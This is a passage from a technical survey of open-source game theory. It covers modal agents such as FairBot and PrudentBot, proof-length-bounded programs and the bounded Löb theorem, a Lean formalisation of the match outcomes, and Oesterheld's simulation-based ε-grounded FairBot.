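A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K, but it and WaitFairBot_(K+1) defect against each other. CooperateBot gets 2 against every WaitFairBot, and no program can get more, because every WaitFairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. A modal agent that gets the best result against every WaitFairBot has to cooperate with DefectBot.

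Barasz and colleagues suspect that going slightly outside the modal framework might remove some of these difficulties. They suggest, for example, a program that cooperates if *some* formal system proves that the opponent both is unexploitable and cooperates. They list the study of such programs as an open problem.

### Would such opponents arise naturally?

Barasz and colleagues reply that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these agents, like DefectBot, do not depend on predictions, and others, like FairBot, depend on them in a meaningful way. Barasz and colleagues write that nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, though they had no formal version of this reasoning.

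This is fair for TrollBot and JustBot as written. It is hard to think of a reason to reward kindness to DefectBot. But the reply does not mention WaitFairBot, and WaitFairBot₀ is one of the sixteen simplest modal agents. A cautious programmer could easily produce it by adding "provided that PA is consistent" to FairBot.

Suppose a programmer dislikes programs that exploit CooperateBot and adds a second test to FairBot. The resulting "protective FairBot", a less contrived relative of TrollBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates both with it and with CooperateBot. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. In the next table, each number is the payoff to the program on the left.

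| | DefectBot | TrollBot | WaitFairBot₀ | Protective FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **FairBot with PA+1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot does no better than DefectBot against these four opponents. A programmer could write the protective FairBot without being malicious or joking. Like PrudentBot's second test, it judges opponents by how they treat a third program. So the appeal to natural opponents requires an explanation of which opponents are likely, and the logic does not provide one.

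### Optimality for updateless decision theory

The search for a weaker kind of optimality continued with single-player decision problems. In updateless decision theory (UDT), a program chooses an action based on what would follow if that program returned it. The modal version goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action for which it finds a proof that "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof, it takes a default action.

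No procedure written in modal formulas is always best, even on *fair* problems, where the outcome provably depends only on the action and not on how the program chose it. For any such procedure T, one can construct a problem that calculates what T does in that same problem and gives the top reward only for a different action. The problem is fair because each action has a fixed reward, but T gets the second-best outcome. A program that blindly takes a different action gets the best one. This is little evidence of better reasoning, because T would do equally well if it were given the result of the calculation.

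Modal UDT does have a weaker guarantee. For every fair problem, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best outcome any program can get. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens this by showing that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival procedure on a fair problem if its proof system is sound and can prove which action the rival takes and what the rival gets. A note on the same page adds that a sufficiently strong consistency axiom is enough, so the axiom doesn't have to be tailored to the problem. This is because, once n is large enough, PA+n proves or disproves every statement about the problem that GL can express without free letters.

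However, the required n depends on the problem. The same is true of WaitFairBot, where some theory is strong enough for each K, but no single theory is strong enough for every K.

The guarantee also does not carry over to modal combat, because opponents there are not fair problems. CooperateBot and the contrary program both cooperate with FairBot, but CooperateBot gets 2 and the contrary program gets 0. This is because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and PA cannot prove this about the contrary program.

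Two opponents are enough to show that no modal agent can do best against every opponent. One is FairBot, and the other cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent *defects*. The highest possible score is 2 against FairBot, which CooperateBot gets, and 3 against the other, which DefectBot gets. To get both scores, a modal agent would have to provably cooperate with FairBot and provably defect against the other. PA can never prove both, which is why PrudentBot's second test uses PA+1. Barasz and colleagues left open whether there is still some natural criterion of optimality, and the work on UDT did not produce one for modal combat.

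### More actions and more players

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, by Alex Mennen, extends the definition of modal combat to any game with finitely many players and actions. An agent must know which player it is, because players may have different actions available. It has one formula for each action, and GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas is true. As before, the formulas may refer only to what PA can prove about the other players' actions against the agent itself or against simpler agents in its place.

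Mennen measures success by the *strong Nash equilibrium*, in which no group of players can do better by changing their strategies together. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has none, because both players would gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation. The modal version has one, for example when one player uses FairBot and the other uses PrudentBot.

The modal version of Matching Pennies has no Nash equilibrium, even if the players choose their agents at random. Mennen's proof uses the fact that every modal agent's action eventually stops changing along the chain of worlds. Consider a program that, at each level, plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's action at the level before. Once the opponent's action stops changing, this program wins. It is not a modal agent, because its own action may keep changing forever, but a version that stops adjusting after some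 level N is one. If N is large enough, that version beats every agent on any given finite list. When a player picks agents at random, some finite list contains the chosen agent with probability as close to 1 as we like. Each player can therefore answer the other's strategy with one that wins with probability close to 1, so no pair of strategies is stable.

Mennen solves this problem by letting the agents themselves randomise. They can play each action with a given probability and prove things about each other's probabilities. Every game then has an equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores its opponents and plays an equilibrium strategy of the original game. In Matching Pennies, each program would play heads half the time.

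A game may still have no strong equilibrium. In another of Mennen's examples, three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins. If two proposals agree, that division takes effect, and otherwise the gold goes overboard. Whatever the pirates do, some pair could gain by taking the third pirate's share. Reading source code does not change this, so Mennen settles for the weaker requirement that an equilibrium be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other strategies would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

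Even this is hard to get if the payoff for exploitation is high. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium, and each gets 2. But if each player tossed a coin to choose between CooperateBot and DefectBot, each would get 3.25 on average. They would do better still by taking turns being exploited, which Mennen arranges with two agents for each player.

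| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **X₁** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **X₂** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

At level 0, X₁ cooperates and X₂ defects. Y₁ and Y₂ respond to this signal in opposite ways. If each player picks one of their two agents at random, both players get 5 on average. Level 0 represents a case that never occurs, so the players can use it to send messages without affecting the real outcome. Mennen shows that with more levels, players who choose their agents independently can achieve any pattern of joint actions in any game.

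These four agents are not in equilibrium, because DefectBot exploits both X₁ and X₂. Mennen constructs an equilibrium worth 5 to each player, but it uses infinitely many agents of ever higher rank. This is unavoidable with agents that do not randomise. If there were a highest rank, the other player could replace an exploited agent with one that recognises the highest-ranking exploiter and defects against it. With bounded rank, no equilibrium gives either player more than 2. Even if agents can randomise, this game has no Pareto-optimal equilibrium of bounded rank.

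It remained open whether every game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium when agents can randomise and there is no limit on rank. Mennen was unsure what a positive answer would mean if it required unlimited rank. A commenter on the post doubted that the theory was worth developing further and preferred logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have not yet proved.

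### Several good outcomes

In the prisoner's dilemma, the obvious deal between two FairBots is mutual cooperation. For other games, one can write a similar program that plays its part of a proposed deal if PA proves that the opponent will play the other part, and otherwise plays an equilibrium of the original game. Barasz and colleagues point out that when such programs play each other, they turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but don't solve that problem.

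Suppose there are two possible deals. One is worth 3 to Row and 2 to Column, the other is worth 2 to Row and 3 to Column, and both players get 0 without a deal. If each program insists on the deal its programmer prefers, neither finds the proof it needs, and both get 0. A program that accepts either deal avoids this, but it gives the opponent a reason to hold out for the deal worth more to the opponent.

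A programmer can instead make the program accept any deal that gives the opponent no more than the programmer considers fair. If Row considers (3, 2) fair and Column considers (2, 3) fair, Row's program accepts any deal that gives Column at most 2, and Column's program accepts any deal that gives Row at most 2. If the game also allows an outcome worth 2 to each, the programs can settle on that. Their combined payoff is then one point lower than under either fair deal, but neither programmer can gain by adopting a more selfish standard of fairness, since each player's payoff depends on what the other considers fair.

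Modal agents can carry out this plan if they consider the possible deals in the same order and use a stronger theory at each step, so that both look for a proof about the same deal in the same theory. This requires some prior agreement, but much less than CliqueBot requires.

Later work addresses the problem without modal agents. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues on players who are sufficiently transparent to each other. They construct strategies that, if everyone adopts them, guarantee each player at least as much as that player's least preferred trade. They argue that each player plausibly has a reason to adopt these strategies. In the example, each player would get at least 2 instead of 0.

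## Playing with a limit on proof length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, may search forever. A program that must return an answer can check only finitely many candidate proofs, so its programmer has to set a limit. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs with a proof budget k, the maximum length of the proofs they search. DupocBot(k) ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a budget. CupodBot(k) ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is the reverse of DupocBot(k).

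```
DupocBot(k)(X):
    if a proof of length at most k shows [X(DupocBot(k)) = C]:
        return C
    else:
        return D

CupodBot(k)(X):
    if a proof of length at most k shows [X(CupodBot(k)) = D]:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

The size of the budget matters even in the simplest matches. Ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects, so CupodBot(10) finds no proof, cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are enough in any reasonable proof language, so CupodBot(10⁹) defects and gets 1.

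Other facts hold for any k. If the proof system is sound, DupocBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only after finding a proof that the opponent defects.

Critch and colleagues have their programs try every text in alphabetical order. With Python's 100 printable characters there are 100ᵏ texts of length k, so no computer could finish the search for a useful k. A different order would lead to the same outcome, and if both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would stop almost at once.

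### Löb's theorem with a budget

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do against each other. Around 95% guessed that both searches would reach the limit without finding a proof, so both programs would defect. The guess is natural, because the regress that seemed to threaten two FairBots would not fit into a proof of length k.

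Critch (2016) showed that a short proof exists after all. The result, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, is a version of Löb's theorem with bounds on proof length. Let S be the proof system, and let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof in S of length at most k".

*Bounded Löb's theorem.* Let p[k] be a statement about the number k. Suppose S proves that □ₖp[k] → p[k] for every k above some number. Then p[k] has a proof of length at most k for every k above some threshold.

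The theorem also holds if the box in the assumption has a smaller limit f(k) on proof length, such as k/2, provided that f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k. The smaller limit leaves room for a few extra lines of proof.

Critch and colleagues list what the proof system must be able to do:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in a number of characters proportional to log k, as ordinary decimal or binary notation does.
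- It allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- If a proof has length k, another proof, at most a fixed number of times longer, verifies that the first one is correct.

The last condition is the length-limited form of internal necessitation, the step from □φ to □□φ. In the original theorem, the proof length needed for verification can be any increasing computable function of k, but the limit on proof length must then grow fast enough to accommodate it.

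The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem, with a limit on proof length attached to each box. Let g be a length limit much smaller than k but much larger than the number of digits in k, for example the square of log k. Let Ψ be a sentence that S proves equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof of length at most g, then p". Both Ψ and p depend on k, and S proves each line below for all large k at once.

| Line | S proves | Reason |
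|---|---|---|
| 1 | If Ψ has a proof of length g, a somewhat longer proof shows that it does | cost of verifying a proof |
| 2 | □_gΨ → □ₖp | joining the two proofs in line 1 gives a proof of p, still shorter than k |
| 3 | □_gΨ → p | line 2 and the assumption □ₖp → p |
| 4 | Ψ | line 3 is what Ψ means |
| 5 | □_gΨ | the proof of line 4 is short enough |
| 6 | p | lines 3 and 5 |

Line 5 works because one proof of line 4 covers every large k. That proof has some fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only the symbols needed to write k. Since g grows faster than the number of digits in k, the total length fits within g for large enough k. The proof of p in line 6 fits within k for the same reason.

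### Two DupocBots

Let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If p[k] has a proof of length at most k, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. S can prove this implication, □ₖp[k] → p[k], from the source code for every k. By the theorem, p[k] has a proof within the budget once k is large enough. Both searches then succeed, and the outcome is (C, C). The same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two CupodBots with a large budget defect against each other.

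The theorem shows that a threshold for "large enough" exists but does not compute it. If k is smaller than the length of the sentence p[k], no proof can fit within the limit and both DupocBots defect. For k between that length and the threshold, the theorem does not determine the outcome.

Duclaux and colleagues' paper of November 2026 does not compute the threshold even for DupocBot's match with CooperateBot. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a theory proves every sentence that holds in all its models, to show that a proof of CooperateBot's cooperation exists, but the theorem does not bound the proof's length. Results that rest on soundness do not need such a bound. For example, DupocBot defects against DefectBot at every k because a false statement has no proof of any length.

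DupocBot cooperates with more than its own copies. Roughly speaking, when its limit on proof length is large, it cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, provided the opponent's own cooperation is easy to verify too. FairBot, which has no limit, would eventually find any proof that its opponent cooperates, however convoluted the opponent's code, but DupocBot defects if the proof is too long.

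The argument also works when the programs act with some randomness. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half and the limit on proof length is large, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, and the probability is 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

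### When a failed search is hard to prove

Without budgets, PA cannot prove that a search for a proof of a false statement fails, so PrudentBot needs PA+1. With budgets, S can prove that a particular search fails by checking all of the finitely many texts of length at most k. But this proof may be far longer than k, in which case a program with budget k would not find it.

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that the proof a program needs can be longer than the limit allows. AntiBot searches for a proof of length at most k that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

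1. Suppose AntiBot finds the proof. Then it cooperates, so the proof has a false conclusion, which is impossible if S is sound.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. The statement "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" is now true, but by step 1 it has no proof of length at most k.
4. Anyone who could prove within k symbols that the search fails, and so that AntiBot defects, would have exactly the proof that step 3 rules out.

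AntiBot is an artificial case, and the argument does not establish how much longer than k such a proof must be in general. That depends on how hard it is for S to prove a limited form of its own consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction. Unlike full consistency, Con(n) has a proof in S for each n, since it can be verified by a finite check. By a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák, the proof must have length at least nᵉ for some constant e greater than 0. Duclaux and colleagues do not know whether a proof of length about n exists, and call this question the bounded consistency problem.

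For these programs, "about n" has to mean very close to n, because a program with budget n could not use a proof of length 2n.

The problem affects matches between quite simple programs. CupodTrollBot defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot should then cooperate too, but to do so it needs a proof of length at most k that a search with budget k fails. If such a proof exists, the outcome is (C, C); otherwise it is (D, C), and DupocBot gets 3 by exploiting a program it was not designed to exploit.

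If DupocBot finds its proof, a few more lines turn it into a proof of the bounded consistency statement Con(n), with n just below k. So if Con(n) had no proof that short, DupocBot's search would fail and the outcome would be (D, C). However, a short proof of Con(n) would not by itself show that DupocBot finds the proof it needs.

### Exchanging C and D

The match between DupocBot and CupodBot seems to depend on the same question. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome is (D, C) for large k, but left this as an open problem. They saw that the two programs are nearly mirror images, with C and D exchanged. If the symmetry were exact, the programs would have to take opposite actions, and since DupocBot's safety rules out (C, D), the outcome would be (D, C). But exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. A proof about C might be slightly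 longer than the corresponding proof about D, and a single extra symbol can put a proof over the fixed length limit.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by building a proof system in which the mirror is perfect. Their system consists of the following parts:

- The language is that of arithmetic plus two constants, one for each action.
- The axioms are those of PA plus one more, which states that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without saying which is which. The system includes this axiom in both orders, so that exchanging the constants turns each version into the other.
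- The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts as one.

Swapping C and D throughout a proof therefore gives another correct proof of the same length, with C and D swapped in the conclusion too.

A sentence normally refers to a program by its code number. Exchanging the two action constants would leave that number unchanged, so the sentence would still be about the old program. Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program and its mirror image the same number, and name each program by that number followed by the two constants, in an order that tells the programs apart. Exchanging the constants then turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

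In this match, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. These two statements are symmetric, so either both have a proof of length at most k or neither does. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, contradicting both proofs. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action, so the outcome is (D, C) at every budget.

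This settles the problem only for one proof system, which treats C and D symmetrically. In a system that treats them slightly differently, one search might succeed where the other narrowly fails, and the argument would not apply. It would be surprising if the outcome depended on how the two constants are spelled, but the proof does not rule that out.

The three-line calculation for FairBot against the reversed program gave the same result, with opposite actions at every level, as the symmetry requires. But it does not prove the budgeted result, because it relies on PA being unable to prove that certain searches fail, whereas S can prove that each budgeted search fails, given a long enough proof. The symmetry argument shows that "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)" is true for every k but never has a proof of length k or less.

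### A refuted example

Critch and colleagues also study programs that search for proofs of "if … then" statements about their own actions. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. By the bounded theorem, two such programs cooperate with each other when k is large, and CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. Without a limit on proof length, CIMCIC's formula is x ↔ □(x → y), which is equivalent to FairBot's x ↔ □y.

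DIMCID(k) is meant to prevent exploitation. It defects if it can prove that, if it cooperates, its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved that once k is large enough, DIMCID defects against any opponent, even CooperateBot. The 2022 paper includes the match against CooperateBot as an exercise, marked "easy", and a footnote gives the answer as (C, C), which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

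Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". The statement "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate, so it is equivalent to "p or q". DIMCID defects exactly when it finds a proof of "p or q". A proof of p gives a proof of "p or q" with a few more symbols, so if p has a short enough proof, DIMCID defects and p is true. By the bounded theorem, p is therefore true for all large k, whichever action the opponent takes.

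The quick calculation would have caught the mistake. DIMCID's formula without a budget is ¬x ↔ □(x → ¬y).

| Level | □(x → ¬y) | DIMCID | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | D | C |
| 1 | true | D | C |

At level 0 every box is true, so DIMCID defects. That makes x → ¬y true at level 0, so the box is still true at level 1, and DIMCID keeps defecting at every later level. CIMCIC differs because finding its proof makes it cooperate. The "if" part of its statement is then true, so the whole statement is true only if its opponent cooperates too.

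The refutation settles another open problem from the 2022 paper. DIMCID defects against everyone when k is large, so DupocBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect.

The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC is harder. Critch and colleagues could rule out only (D, C), since CupodBot never exploits its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k the outcome depends on what the two searches find:

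- If CIMCIC finds its proof, both programs cooperate.
- If CIMCIC finds nothing and CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If both searches fail, the outcome is (C, D).

If either search succeeded, it would give a short proof of bounded consistency, so the problem remains open. Without limits on proof length, CIMCIC acts like FairBot, and the calculation gives (C, D).

### Checking the matches by computer

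Mistakes like the one about DIMCID are easy to make by hand, which is one reason Duclaux and colleagues wrote their whole theory in the proof checker Lean 4. The result has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote most of the code in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure. Lean checks every step, so to trust the results, a reader has to examine only ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and what a program plays.

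About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact, the budgeted form of internal necessitation. Critch and colleagues had assumed that S can verify a proof using a second proof whose length is proportional to the first's. The Lean library proves a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in the first proof's length. This is enough because the bounded theorem only requires S to verify very short proofs, whose lengths are comparable to a power of log k. Even the sixteenth power of such a length is eventually much smaller than k.

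The library covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy. Some of these programs run their opponent's code instead of searching for proofs. The library proves the outcome of 69 pairings for large budgets. For each of the other nine, it proves which outcome follows if a certain search succeeds and which follows if that search fails, and shows that success would give a short proof of bounded consistency.

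All nine involve DupocBot or CIMCIC, the two programs in the collection that cooperate only after finding a proof. One of their opponents, DBot, runs the other program's code against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what that program did. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To prove this, DupocBot would have to prove that its own search fails against DefectBot. The outcome is (C, C) if that proof fits in the budget and (D, C) if it does not.

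An earlier library, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine programs and the 45 pairings among them. It gives handwritten Lean proofs of the outcomes, then introduces a system of AI agents that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a Lean-checked theorem about what the strategy does. Without human help, the system re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes. This removes much of the work of proving a match's outcome, though a person still has to check that the formal program fits the description.

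Both libraries prove what the programs would do without running them. Duclaux and colleagues note that each search is finite but far too long to finish in practice. They also used the outcomes to look for equilibria and simulate populations of programs.

### PrudentBot on a budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether there is a version of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length. Such a program, PrudentBot(k), is easy to write. Like PrudentBot, it looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it and a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, but each proof can have length at most k. Duclaux and colleagues added PrudentBot(k) to their library and worked out its matches for large k. The outcome sometimes depends on whether a proof that a search fails can fit within the same length limit as the search.

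| PrudentBot(k) against | If no such proof fits | If the proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | (D, C) | (D, C) |
| DefectBot | (D, D) | (D, D) |
| DupocBot(k) | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CIMCIC(k) | (D, D) | (C, C) |
| CupodBot(k) | (D, C) | (D, D) |
| PrudentBot(k) | (D, D) | (C, C) |

DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails. PrudentBot(k) has to prove this failure within k symbols, and it faces the same task when it plays a copy of itself. So whether PrudentBot(k) cooperates with itself depends on an open question about proof length.

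If no such proof fits, PrudentBot(k) defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it on, including itself, so it does no better against most of them than DefectBot would. The variant of PrudentBot that uses PA for both tests, with no limit on proof length, has the same problem. If the proof does fit, PrudentBot(k) gains a point in its matches with DupocBot, CIMCIC and itself, but loses two against CupodBot, which can then prove that PrudentBot(k) will defect.

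This complicates the 2014 paper's claim that its theorems carry over to programs with limited searches if one chooses the right parameters. The claim is correct for FairBot. Two FairBots cooperate once their limits are high enough, as Barasz and colleagues pointed out in their LessWrong summary and the bounded theorem confirms. For PrudentBot, raising a single shared budget is not known to help, because the search that PrudentBot must prove unsuccessful grows with the budget.

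Giving PrudentBot's two tests separate budgets should help. Suppose it plays against DupocBot(k), keeping the budget k for its first test but using a much larger budget K for its second, large enough to write out a check of every text of length k or less.

1. If no proof of length at most k shows that DefectBot cooperates, the complete check is a proof that DupocBot's search fails. It fits within K, so PrudentBot's second test succeeds.
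2. If there were such a proof, S would be inconsistent. It would then have a short proof of every statement, including the one that the second test requires, so the test would succeed in this case too.
3. S can carry out this reasoning for all k at once, with a proof of fixed length. It therefore has a short proof that the second test succeeds, without having to prove its own consistency.
4. What remains is PrudentBot's first test and DupocBot's only test. These form a Löbian circle, and by the bounded theorem both programs cooperate when k is large.

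The same reasoning applies to two PrudentBots with budgets k and K, because each one defects against DefectBot as soon as its first test fails. K takes the place of PA+1.

The number of texts to check grows exponentially with k, and K has to grow with it. K may then have more than k digits, in which case DupocBot(k) could not even write down the name of an opponent whose code spells K out in full. The code would have to give K by a formula, such as a power. PrudentBot's second test would also still depend on the open question against a DupocBot whose own budget is close to K. Two PrudentBots therefore need second budgets far larger than each other's first budgets. This condition resembles the one for versions without a budget, where each program's second theory must prove the consistency of the other's first. So the 2014 paper may well be right about PrudentBot, but PrudentBot needs two very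 different budgets instead of one large one.

A similar difficulty appears in games with more than two actions. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the prisoner's dilemma, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. They want a program that cooperates if it can prove mutual cooperation, otherwise defects if it can prove mutual defection, and otherwise encroaches. The second search matters only if the first fails, so an opponent must prove that the first fails before it can prove that the program will defect. They left how to construct such a program as an open problem.

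### How large is the threshold?

Nobody knows how large k has to be for two DupocBots to cooperate, which is the largest gap in the theory of budgeted play. Critch and colleagues asked for a version of GL that tracks proof lengths, and for an extension of the *provability* program that would report the budget each search in a match requires. They also conjectured that two DupocBots with a cleverer search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

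The first open problem in Levine's September 2026 survey is about the threshold. Suppose S has a proof of length k that □P → P, for some sentence P. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Levine asks how long the shortest proof of P can be, as a function of k and the length of P. According to him, a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would make it possible to calculate a sufficient limit on proof length, whereas the argument now shows only that one exists.

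The problem includes a more concrete task for a specific proof system and coding, which is to "establish the internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then use "the repaired cooperation argument" to find an explicit threshold for two FairBots with a budget. The problem statement does not explain what needed repair, but the mention of internal domination suggests an answer. Lines 2 and 5 in the proof of the bounded theorem depend on one length eventually exceeding another. Since these lines belong to a proof in S, the inequalities must be provable in S as well as true. The theorem as Critch and colleagues restate it requires that the budget f(k) grow fast enough, but not that S prove this. The repair may be to add that requirement.

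If so, it does not undermine the result that two DupocBots cooperate. Their limit on proof length is k itself, which is simple enough for S to reason about, and Lean has checked the proof.

Duclaux and colleagues have since supplied much of what the task needs: a definite proof system, a definite coding, and a proof inside the system of how much work it takes to verify a proof. They did not compute the threshold. Some of their steps use the completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists but does not give its length, so someone would have to write those proofs out and count the symbols. The first threshold calculated might also be discouragingly large. The sixteenth power of log₂ k, for instance, does not stay below k until k passes about 3 × 10³², so a threshold calculated from that bound could be at least this large, even if two DupocBots actually begin to cooperate at a much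 smaller k.

Levine suggests first running the limited search on two explicit programs, using a weak proof system, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this experiment for a family of pairs would begin to show whether the threshold grows only polynomially with program length.

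## Using simulation in place of proof

The proof searches of the last section are too long to run, and nobody knows how large a budget two DupocBots need in order to cooperate. Running the opponent's code avoids both problems, as long as something stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) does this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot, which has a small probability ε of cooperating without looking at its opponent.

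```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds take place only in simulation, and the programs play the real game once.

### Why the runs end

Suppose the program plays its own copy. With probability 1 − ε it simulates the copy, which with probability 1 − ε simulates the program, and so on. The probability of at least n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

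The expected number of nested simulations is the sum of these probabilities from n = 1 upward, which is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 when ε = 0.1. The innermost run cooperates and every run above it copies that move, so the outcome is (C, C) at any depth. The two programs may use different values of ε, and one may use 0, which makes it the naive copier that never finishes against itself.

Most of this work is repetition. In episode *49* of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with Oesterheld, the host Daniel Filan calls it wasteful, since a proof of cooperation takes the same effort however small ε is. The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also describes long run times as a problem. Oesterheld largely agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the depth at random and work out the result directly. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it would start with C and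 copy it once for each level of depth, without any nested runs.

### When cooperation is the best reply

Suppose an opponent cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with probability p. It receives the same input in the simulation as in the real match, so it cooperates with probability p there too. ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

With the standard payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, starting from 1 point each. The opponent's expected payoff is 1 + 2q − p, which works out as

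1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of cooperating, so it does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. Two ε-grounded FairBots are then a program equilibrium. If ε is above 1/2, the opponent does best by always defecting, because the program cooperates too often regardless of what the opponent does. The threshold depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of 2/3.

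ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so it can be exploited. A smaller ε reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations.

| ε | Expected depth against a copy | Program's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |

DefectBot scores 3ε more than its opponent on average. Tit for tat has the same weakness against a constant defector. It falls 3 points behind in the first round and no further after that. If the repeated game ends with probability ε after each round, it lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the deficit is again 3ε per round.

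This match reflects a more general result that Oesterheld proved. A similar construction turns strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs that inherit the strategies' properties. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε and otherwise applies the strategy to the opponent's simulated move. This works only for strategies that depend on nothing but the opponent's last move. It excludes grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, and win-stay, lose-switch, which also depends on the player's own last move.

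### Simulation and proof compared

Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and provability as closely related, because a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. This is true for a deterministic opponent. But a single run of a randomising opponent shows only what it did with one set of random numbers, while a proof can cover all of them.

| | ε-grounded FairBot | DupocBot(k) |
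|---|---|---|
| What it computes | one run of the opponent, with any runs nested inside it | a search of all proofs up to length k |
| Against its own copy | (C, C) for any ε above 0 | (C, C) once k passes an unknown threshold |
| Against DefectBot | cooperates with probability ε | always defects |
| Against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates if k is large enough |
| Source of randomness | a private random number | none |

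Extra spaces in the opponent's code, or a different programming language, don't change how either program plays. Simulation also works on code that nobody can interpret. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network, where it may be impossible to prove anything about the output. But if the opponent loops forever, so does ε-grounded FairBot's simulation of it.

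Both programs pass up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld doubts that this is always a mistake and describes an opponent who chooses at random from a numbered list of programs. Program 0 is CooperateBot. Each later program cooperates if and only if the other side cooperates with the program just before it on the list. A program that meets CooperateBot may therefore be inside a simulation run by program 1.

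Suppose the opponent picks program n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. A program that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 point if the opponent picks program 0 and loses 2 if the opponent picks program 1. The expected gain is ε and the expected loss is 2ε(1 − ε), so cooperating is better when ε is below 1/2. The list is in effect ε-grounded FairBot, except that the programmer randomizes instead of the program. This is a good reason to cooperate with a CooperateBot if a specialist submitted it, but a poor one if a beginner wrote it, as Oesterheld also concedes.

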